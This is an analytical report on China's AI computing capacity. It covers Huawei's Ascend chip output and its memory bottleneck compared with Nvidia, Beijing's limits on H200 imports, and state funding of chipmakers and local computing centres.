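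SMIC's yields are a trade secret. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports of yields below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same process generation. Yields usually rise as a factory gains experience, so SMIC's may have improved since then.

### The shortage of memory

SMIC could probably make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. Patel and colleagues estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of dies, and that SMIC would have advanced capacity for at least 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. They found that the bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Beijing apparently agreed, because in trade talks it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

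Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between Washington's announcement of controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Patel and colleagues calculated that the whole stockpile would be enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026.

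ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is the most likely replacement. In late October 2026, it planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean company SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters). CXMT would have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. Hess (2026) connected the decision to go ahead anyway with China's memory shortage and the restrictions on importing equipment (*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

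The policy of buying Chinese may have contributed to the delay in producing HBM, the component that Huawei needs most. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed CXMT's slow progress towards mass production to technical barriers and to "localization mandates", which require the use of domestic suppliers. According to Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

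### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column in the table below gives those chip counts multiplied by each chip's rated processing power.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
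| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will total 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to about 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip has the processing power of 3.9 H100s and the average Ascend 0.59, so each Nvidia chip is about 6.6 times as powerful. Together, these differences give Nvidia about 26 times Huawei's total processing power; Epoch AI's rounded figure is 25. Even at the end of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

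Chips that depend on foreign memory provide more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in this estimate. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high, given Downing's report. But if Huawei made none of the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, its output would fall only from 3.8 to about 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

Estimates of Huawei's production have a poor record, though. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make even a million chips in 2026. Their forecast for Chinese HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, is close to Epoch AI's later figure, although Epoch AI used some of their data. Their main mistake was to dismiss slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei uses slower memory in the 950PR, which handles the stage at which a model processes a user's prompt. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic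 but relatively little movement of data. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, so the company has partly worked around the HBM shortage by making a chip with fewer uses.

McGuire's comparison gives a similar result with different assumptions. In his median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and produces less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Assuming two million chips raised the figure only to 4 percent.

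### Huawei's larger systems

Huawei acknowledges that its individual chips are weaker and tries to compensate by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and Huawei planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192, in the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia's standard rack links 72. At low precision, a full SuperPoD has about 17 times the rated processing power of a rack of Nvidia's B300s, but uses 114 times as many chips.

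Epoch AI considers this the area in which Huawei is most competitive, but notes that the two kinds of system are not directly comparable. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at once. In the SuperPoD, neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data for distant chips has to pass through shared links that can become congested. Programmers can reduce congestion by keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips, which suits some model designs well. Huawei has not published measurements of how well its largest systems perform under heavy load.

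Huawei may already match Nvidia on performance per dollar in some uses. If an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, often limits how fast a chip can generate text. Nvidia still offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

### Software and training

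How much of a chip's rated power a developer can use depends heavily on software. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one piece of software and 9,228 with another. Nvidia has been improving CUDA, the software for programming its chips, since 2007. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, more than a decade later. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with the roughly 76 percent expected from its specifications. The H100e figures for Huawei are therefore probably too high.

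These faults do more harm in training than in running a finished model. A company can serve users from many separate groups of chips, and if one group crashes, the others keep working. In a large training run, the chips have to wait for one another, so a single failure can stop them all. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day. A developer using weaker chips needs more of them, which makes failures more frequent.

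DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known test. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. This is unusually direct evidence that reliance on domestic chips slowed a leading developer, but the length of the delay is unclear because DeepSeek has not released a schedule that would separate the failed attempt from other causes.

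Chinese companies can train useful models on domestic hardware. In January 2024 iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company, released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and a reasoning model followed a year later. Huawei has also trained models on its own chips, though the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips. But Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

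CANN could improve quickly if more developers used it. They would find faults, Huawei would fix them, and the better software would attract more users. Nvidia benefited from the same process for years. Chinese developers have good reasons to take part, since they are short of chips and many already publish their methods. Epoch AI thinks this process has begun but CANN remains years behind CUDA.

### The Horinger data centre and the cost of electricity

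Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much power Chinese chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images of the cooling equipment, that the site has about 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts (MW) for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. The site uses both Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Nvidia's B200 does about twice as many operations per unit of energy as the 910C, and 2.4 times as many as the 910B. If the other equipment's power needs fell in proportion, B200s could provide the same computing power with 70 to 85 MW.

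Weaker chips therefore roughly double Horinger's electricity use, but this adds little to its total costs. At full load, its computers would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $90 million a year, about half of it because the chips are less efficient. Epoch AI puts the cost of building the site at $6.4 billion, or nearly $1.3 billion a year if Huawei spreads it over five years. The extra electricity adds 3 or 4 percent to that.

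China can also supply the power. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and McGuire lists generation among the areas in which China equals or surpasses it. At the rate of consumption Horinger gives, all the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts. Matching Nvidia's output for the year would take about 39 million chips similar to the Ascends, which would need about 48 gigawatts. Supplying that much power would be a challenge even for China, but Huawei can make only 1.5 million chips.

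In the United States, many new data centres wait years for a grid connection, and some developers have installed their own gas turbines to avoid the wait. These delays reduce the American lead but would have to be extremely severe to remove it. If half the chips Nvidia makes in 2026 sat idle for lack of power, the other half would still have about 13 times the computing power of all of Huawei's.

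Horinger's history also suggests that Chinese developers run out of chips before electricity. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building was operating by June 2025, and the site reached its present size in August 2026. McGuire put xAI's Colossus, the largest AI data centre operating in December 2025, at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s, more than three times Horinger's present capacity. Companies have filled only about 76 percent of the rack space in the district around Horinger. A shortage of chips would explain this better than a shortage of power, though weak demand could also be the cause. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, with 351 MW for its computers. That is 2.5 kilowatts per H100e, so the chips in the next buildings would not make the site more efficient by this measure.

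### Projections to 2030

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei's output will depend mostly on how fast CXMT and its smaller competitor XMC can expand. Epoch AI calculated several scenarios.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | Less than 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | About 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Almost 1 million | About 1% |
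| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

In the scenarios that use only Chinese HBM, the gap comes less from memory and more from computing power per gigabyte over time. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to about nine times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. China would lose much of the benefit of its progress on memory because Nvidia's chips would have improved faster.

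Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Even if this works, the first Ascend chip to approach Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, will arrive in late 2028.

Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, a technique for stacking layers of transistors. The company says that its first phone chip to use the technique has 54 percent more transistors in the same area and uses 41 percent less power. It aims to match the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. But phone chips are much easier to stack than AI chips because they are smaller and produce less heat. With the yields in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent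 of those made from the largest dies would. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship chips with stacked logic in 2028.

The 2028 projections assume that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get about two-thirds of it. Both figures could be too high or too low. If other Chinese chip designers took a larger share, Huawei's output would fall but China's total would not. Huawei could also make more chips by using slower memory, as it did in 2026, although its published plans through 2029 do not include this. New model designs might need less memory bandwidth, but they would help Nvidia's customers too.

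None of these changes would come close to closing the gap by 2030. Even in the optimistic scenario, which already assumes that Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold over four years, Huawei would make only about a seventh as much in 2030 as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. For China to catch up sooner, Washington would have to relax its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, or Chinese companies would have to develop advanced lithography years earlier than Epoch AI expects.

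### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia purchases

In 2025 Beijing restricted imports of the American H20 chip soon after Washington had allowed its sale to China again, even though domestic chips were scarce. That November, Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

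The decision became harder when Washington began to license the H200. According to McGuire's reading of Huawei's plans, no Ascend chip will surpass the H200 until the end of 2027. In July 2026, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Companies had to say how many they wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. Officials wanted them to use the H200s for training and to favour Chinese chips for running models.

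The analysts Feng consulted for *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a training bottleneck temporarily while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. Beijing is so committed to domestic chips that it probably would not have made an exception for training if it thought Ascend chips were good enough.

Few H200s have reached the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowances, which may be as high as 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. Chips kept there cannot benefit from China's advantage in electricity.

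By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

An H200 has the same rated processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100e. That equals eight months of Huawei's production, or about a fifth of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use from all sources. Beijing could still let the chips in, but they lose value as newer chips appear, and developers cannot recover the months they spent without them.

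Prices and orders show strong Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker workstation chips that Nvidia can sell without breaking the export controls. Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total, and one source said that Nvidia might deliver only 5 to 10 percent of them. The orders probably include some duplication, since buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have a reason to ask for more.

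### Market share and total computing power

Huawei has gained customers quickly. Patel and colleagues count about 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates almost double the 2025 figure for 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to produce nearly twice as much computing power in 2026 alone as ChinaTalk attributed to all of China's legal purchases of foreign AI chips. This is a considerable achievement for a company that has lost its legal access to TSMC and foreign HBM.

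Over the same period, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from about 90 percent before the export controls to what its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put at about half by May 2025. He has since described its share of China's data centre market as effectively zero.

Huawei's share of the Chinese market can grow while Chinese developers' total supply of computing power shrinks. Suppose they buy 90 units of computing power from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei doubles its output, Huawei's share rises from 10 to 100 percent, but the developers get 20 units instead of 100. Chip counts can also overstate growth in computing power. Huawei will ship almost 90 percent more chips in 2026 but only about 60 percent more computing power, because the new Ascend chips are each weaker than the 910C.

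### Less computing power now for a stronger industry later

Beijing's best reason for keeping Nvidia out is that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. A developer that builds everything on CUDA would then have to start again on Ascend. Customers who have no choice but to buy from Huawei also give it revenue, fault reports and a reason to expand. The prospect of future sales also encourages memory companies to build plants that will take years to pay for themselves.

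But guaranteed demand does little for a company that can already sell everything it makes. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's production, and Chinese companies are paying high prices for almost any capable chip, so keeping an H200 in Hong Kong doesn't allow Huawei to sell another Ascend in 2026. The policy could increase domestic production later, perhaps from 2028, if China has enough HBM by then and Huawei has to compete for customers. Promising to protect the market from then on would hurt developers much less than blocking imports during the shortage, although chipmakers might not believe the promise if Beijing had just let Nvidia back in.

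McGuire offered another explanation in December 2025, arguing that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington's decision that month to allow H200 sales to China fits his theory. But Beijing was then reluctant to accept large numbers of H200s, which is harder to explain unless Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

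The compromise of July 2026 reduces the harm by allowing American chips for training, where Ascend is weakest. But a company with only 10,000 H200s could not train a model the size of GPT-5 in a practical amount of time. That many chips would be a useful addition for DeepSeek but a small one for ByteDance.

Beijing has therefore made the shortage worse in 2026 through its own policy. It could reverse that policy within weeks, and approving the chips already in Hong Kong would give developers more computing power than CXMT's memory is likely to provide before 2028. The restrictions on lithography and HBM would remain, and Chinese companies probably won't overcome them until after 2030.

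## The Big Fund, local computing centres and state money that is hard to trace

SMIC and CXMT, on which Huawei's chips increasingly depend, both grew with state money. Local governments have also paid for hundreds of computing centres, many of which are partly idle while DeepSeek restricts its users for lack of compute. Critics of China's industrial policy argue that officials and managers can waste or steal state money because outsiders cannot trace much of it, and that Chinese AI would develop faster if the money were better spent. There is strong evidence of waste, but much weaker evidence that secrecy caused it or that it slowed frontier AI.

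### How the money reaches companies

Alongside the central government's Big Fund, provinces and cities run most of the country's government guidance funds, which buy stakes in a wider range of favoured industries. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, explained that a government sets a guidance fund's target size, contributes 20 to 30 percent and hopes private investors will supply the rest. The rest often comes from state-owned companies and state banks, so the state's real share is larger than it appears.

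Local governments also give companies grants, cheap land and computing vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $75 million) a year in vouchers for training models. The three state-owned telecom companies build data centres out of their own budgets and own a third of national capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

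State banks lend to all of these builders. Many AI companies own little property, so in 2026 some banks also began to offer "token loans" based on a company's use of AI and computing power. Caixin Global's *Chinese Banks Launch Token Loans to Fund AI Firms* (2026) puts the typical loan at several million yuan. At November's price, five million yuan would rent about 12 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. That might help a small software company, but it would be far too few chips to train a frontier model.

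Disclosure varies by route, and depends largely on whether a company sells shares to the public.

| Route | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund | Its shareholders, promised capital and large stakes in listed companies | Its full portfolio, the prices it paid and its returns |
| Guidance funds | Name, manager and target size | Money invested, holdings and losses |
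| Grants | Amounts that listed companies received | Amounts that unlisted companies received |
| Computing vouchers | Rules and yearly budget | How much each company claimed |
| State bank loans | Total lending by industry | Borrowers and terms |
| State telephone companies | Total spending on computing | Profits or losses of each data centre |

DeepSeek, Moonshot and most of the local companies that build computing centres are unlisted, so outsiders know least about some of the most important recipients of state money. Recorded Future estimated, with low confidence, that the central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. It also estimated that guidance funds invest about $16 billion a year in AI-related companies, broadly defined. That figure includes the private money in those funds.

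### Announced and invested sums

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Trivium China (2026), a research company, pointed out that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment that new guidelines would encourage. Readers who saw both figures could easily have counted the same money twice. Most of the money would come from companies, so neither figure was a government budget.

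Guidance funds often fail to raise what they announce. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (2021), Luong, Arnold and Murphy counted 1,741 funds as of early 2020, with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43 percent of the target, and may not have invested all of it.

Even promised capital can take years to arrive. When six state banks joined the Big Fund's third round in 2024, they told shareholders they expected to pay their contributions within ten years. Money can also appear in several totals as it passes from one fund to another. The third round is a partner in a 60 billion yuan national AI fund that started in January 2025, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice.

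Some kinds of support never appear in these announcements. *Industrial Policy in China* (2025), an International Monetary Fund paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, counts tax breaks, cheap land and cheap credit as well as cash subsidies. It puts the total for all favoured industries at about 4 percent of GDP a year, about half of it in cash. Headlines can therefore exaggerate a particular programme and still understate state support overall.

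### The Big Fund's three rounds

The Ministry of Finance, China Development Bank and several state companies started the Big Fund in September 2014.

| Round | Start | Promised capital |
|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan |

The Big Fund's rounds total 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. About two-thirds of the first round went to chip factories. Later rounds gave more attention to equipment and materials, which Chinese factories were finding harder to buy abroad.

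In July 2022 the Communist Party's disciplinary commission announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, which managed the fund's investments. Investigations of several other managers followed within weeks. The commission cited serious violations of discipline and law but gave no figure for the fund's losses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its capital the managers had cost it. Beijing evidently still valued the fund, because it launched the largest round less than two years later.

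Some of the fund's investments now matter a great deal to Chinese AI. In 2020 the second round put $1.5 billion into the SMIC subsidiary that runs the company's most advanced production lines. In 2023 it agreed to put 14.6 billion yuan into a new CXMT memory plant. Private investors would probably not have paid for these factories on the same scale, since an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars and may lose money for years. Without the Big Fund, Huawei might have had no domestic chipmaker when it lost access to TSMC.

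### Tsinghua Unigroup and HSMC

Tsinghua Unigroup was a chip group majority-owned by Tsinghua University. Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, borrowed heavily to buy other companies, and in 2015 the group informally offered $23 billion for the American memory-chip maker Micron. In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond. It owed about 200 billion yuan in total and went into court-supervised restructuring in 2021. Buyers led by two investment companies, JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, took it over in July 2022. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a suspended death sentence, which usually becomes life imprisonment, for offences that included embezzling state assets.

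Part of what Unigroup had built survived its collapse. In 2016 Unigroup, the Big Fund and investors from Hubei province set up Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which became China's leading maker of flash memory for storage. *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019), a study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examined government support for 21 large chip companies and found that two of them, SMIC and Unigroup, received support worth more than 30 percent of their revenue. SMIC is now China's most important chip manufacturer, while Unigroup went bankrupt, so the amount of state support is a poor predictor of how well a company will use it.

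Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) never produced a chip. Its founders, who had little experience in the industry, started the company with a district government in Wuhan in November 2017 and announced a 128 billion yuan factory for advanced chips. In 2019 they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. HSMC bought an advanced lithography machine from ASML, then used it as collateral for a loan of about 580 million yuan from a local bank. In July 2020 the district government reported that the project was badly short of money and could stop at any time. The local government took it over that November, and HSMC dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021.

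According to China's public company register, HSMC's main private shareholder had promised 1.8 billion yuan and paid nothing, while the district had paid its 200 million in full. Secrecy does not explain what happened very well, because officials could have checked this in minutes but had strong reasons to want the project to go ahead.

The Big Fund stayed out of HSMC. Its managers may have been corrupt, but they understood the industry much better than a district government did. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least six large chip projects that failed in the three years to early 2022, after receiving at least $2.3 billion, much of it from governments. That sum is only about 2 percent of what investors have promised to the Big Fund.

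### Why officials build computing centres

The central government promotes local leaders partly based on economic growth. A data centre adds to local investment as soon as construction begins, but its losses may not become obvious until the leader who approved it has moved on. An editorial by the business newspaper Yicai, *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026), blamed the rush to build on "distorted incentives", because a computing centre brings a local government GDP and tax revenue whether or not AI companies want what it offers.

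In Zhongwei, a small city in the western region of Ningxia, investment in the information sector grew more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, and its share of all local investment rose from under 9 percent to almost 47 percent. Zhejiang Online's *潮声丨算力产业“下沉”，五线小城站上AI风口* (2026) reported that companies had agreed to build eight very large AI computing centres there for 188.5 billion yuan, nearly three times the city's annual economic output. Zhongwei has cheap land, a cool climate and plentiful wind and solar power, so it makes some sense to build data centres there.

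Many places without these advantages have copied the idea. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 mention AI in their latest five-year plans, according to *全国500座智算中心* (Saige Dadao, 2026). Governments and companies put 458 computing-centre projects out to tender in 2024, and the rural county of Dong'e in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Local governments judge these projects by the money invested, the number of racks and the total petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second), while customers care about the hourly price of using a chip and whether their software will run on it.

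Subsidies made the problem worse. According to Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), construction grants and vouchers drew in companies that knew little about computing, and some of their centres were out of date by the time they opened. Local governments can also borrow cheaply through companies they own. Rhodium Group's *China’s Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) found that banks made 58 percent of their loans in December 2025 at or below the prime rate, the benchmark for lending to good customers. It attributed this to a shift in lending from private companies to state-owned ones, which can press banks for lower rates.

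### How much capacity is idle

In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. That July, Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled data centre projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023, and cited an estimate that some centres used only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. A 2026 JPMorgan report also gave an estimate of up to 80 percent unused, but for all of China's data centres. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objected that this figure combined ordinary data centres with those built for AI.

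The same article distinguishes five meanings of "utilisation": the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of that equipment switched on, how busy the chips are, how much of their work contributes to training, and how much of it earns money. These measures can give very different numbers for the same building. At the end of June 2026, equipment filled 71.4 percent of the racks in China's computing facilities. Zhang Jin, a Tencent Cloud manager, put average utilisation at AI centres below 30 percent, but he calculated that by multiplying the share of time the chips were busy (about half) by their speed while busy (about 60 percent of the rated speed).

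By Zhang's formula, a centre whose chips never stopped would still score only 60 percent, because no chip reaches its rated speed in normal use. Even 40 percent is respectable for a large training run. His figure therefore doesn't show that China wastes 70 yuan of every 100 it spends on computing power, though many people took it that way.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has a more careful statistic. It found that AI centres supplied 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 (a card-hour is one chip for one hour) and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. But only about 434,000 chips, available all year, would supply 3.8 billion card-hours. Huawei alone shipped three times that many chips in 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies had also bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s. Unless the institute counts cards in some unusual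 way, its figure probably leaves out most of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves. Alibaba's chief executive says almost none of the company's chips are idle.

The unused 2.4 billion card-hours are equivalent to about 274,000 chips idle all year. If every one were as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would total about 210,000 H100e, about a third of the computing power of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The true figure is probably lower, since many idle chips are weaker than the 910C.

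### Idle centres during a shortage

According to the same institute, demand for AI computing power in China grew 417 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew 128 percent. If the two had been equal a year earlier, demand would now be 2.3 times supply. Yet many centres are unused, mostly because of their chips. Guo (2026) reported in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are full and have already sold their future capacity, while most of those with chips from smaller brands are idle because few developers will adapt their software to an unfamiliar chip. *算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026), published in the Party newspaper Study Times, also criticised local state companies for buying mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with larger models.

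Combining these chips would be difficult even if developers wanted them. A hundred centres with a thousand chips each have as many chips as one very large cluster, but connections between cities are too slow for them to train one large model efficiently. China's national computing network had connected 578 pools of computing power by October 2026, but Guo says efficiency still falls sharply when a job runs across different brands of chip. The centres also have different owners, who lack a trusted way to measure and bill for work that passes between them, according to the Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026).

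Some operators lack technical knowledge, which is a separate problem and easier to fix. The Economic Daily describes a centre that was mostly unused because its staff did not understand the software that came with the chips. After the manufacturer sent engineers, utilisation rose above 80 percent. Many local governments had expected users to move in and look after themselves, like tenants in an office block. Some early buildings also have ceilings too low for the liquid cooling that newer chips need.

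Location probably matters less than Chinese commentators often suggest. By Guo's figures, western China has 33 percent of the country's AI computing power but only about 11 percent of the demand. Data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai. That delay is too long for a self-driving car, but a person who expects a chatbot to take several seconds will hardly notice it. Training a model doesn't require nearby users. DeepSeek and Z.ai run models in Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu, so distance does not put off developers when a site has the right chips.

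Idle centres could therefore relieve part of the shortage, mainly by serving small customers and running models that are already trained. They could help much less with training a successor to Kimi K3.

### The new investment of 2026

Money is flowing into the industry again. In mid-November 2026, Caixin's weekly magazine ran a cover story whose title translates as "Funds pour into computing centres". China Mobile, the largest state telephone company, plans to invest 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027, according to Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026). Towns are also still competing. Shatian, in the southern city of Dongguan, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, according to Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026).

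Many of the new centres have customers before they open, unlike many of those from 2023 and 2024. CFi's *算力机柜“一柜难求”背后* (2026) reports that China Telecom has leased an entire building in Qingyang to one large client, and that an official in Zhongwei said companies there had orders in hand and were waiting for space. It also found that a building takes eight to ten years to pay for itself because large tenants bargain hard on rent. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity and rents nearly all of the space it uses.

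If local governments build too many computing centres, tenants such as ByteDance pay less rent. A state-owned landlord's losses are partly a subsidy to its tenants, including AI developers. These losses are a poor use of public money, but they don't slow the developers down.

Beijing is trying to stop the least promising projects. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up guidance funds to attract companies from elsewhere. In October 2026 Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion of technology industries, and the Study Times article repeated his warning a month later. Large projects now need national approval before construction starts, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). These rules may prevent another round of empty centres, but officials who want growth will still look for ways around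 them.

### Studies of subsidies and state investment

*Picking Winners?* (2023) by Branstetter, Li and Ren, the best-known study of Chinese subsidies, used the 2007 to 2018 annual reports of listed companies, which have to state the subsidies they receive. The government tended to subsidise less productive companies, and their productivity then grew more slowly than that of similar companies with less support. Subsidies for research and new equipment did no more for productivity than other subsidies. Subsidies did increase employment, which may be what some local officials wanted.

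This is good evidence against the idea that the state reliably picks winners. But officials may give money to companies they already expect to struggle, and the study's controls can't entirely rule this out. The study also measured only the companies that received subsidies. A memory factory with poor returns could still be very valuable to Huawei, but that benefit would not appear in the factory's own productivity.

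*Industrial Policy Implementation*, by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, estimates what would have happened without China's shipbuilding subsidies between 2006 and 2013, using a model of how shipyards decide to open, invest and close. China's share of the world market rose sharply, but the gains amounted to only about 18 percent of what the government spent. Payments that encouraged new companies to enter were especially wasteful because they produced many small shipyards that later stood idle, a close parallel to the county computing centres. Yet China did become the world's largest shipbuilder, so a government that cares more about market share than profit might consider the money well spent.

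Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated that industrial policy lowered productivity across China's economy by about 1.2 percent because it moved workers and capital into less productive uses. That is a serious loss for a large economy, but far too small to explain why American companies have many times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

Results for AI companies are more favourable. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) compares government and private venture capital. Government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen, and private investors often invested in them after the government did. However, small companies can grow quickly in percentage terms without becoming important, and the study did not test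 whether any of them improved frontier models.

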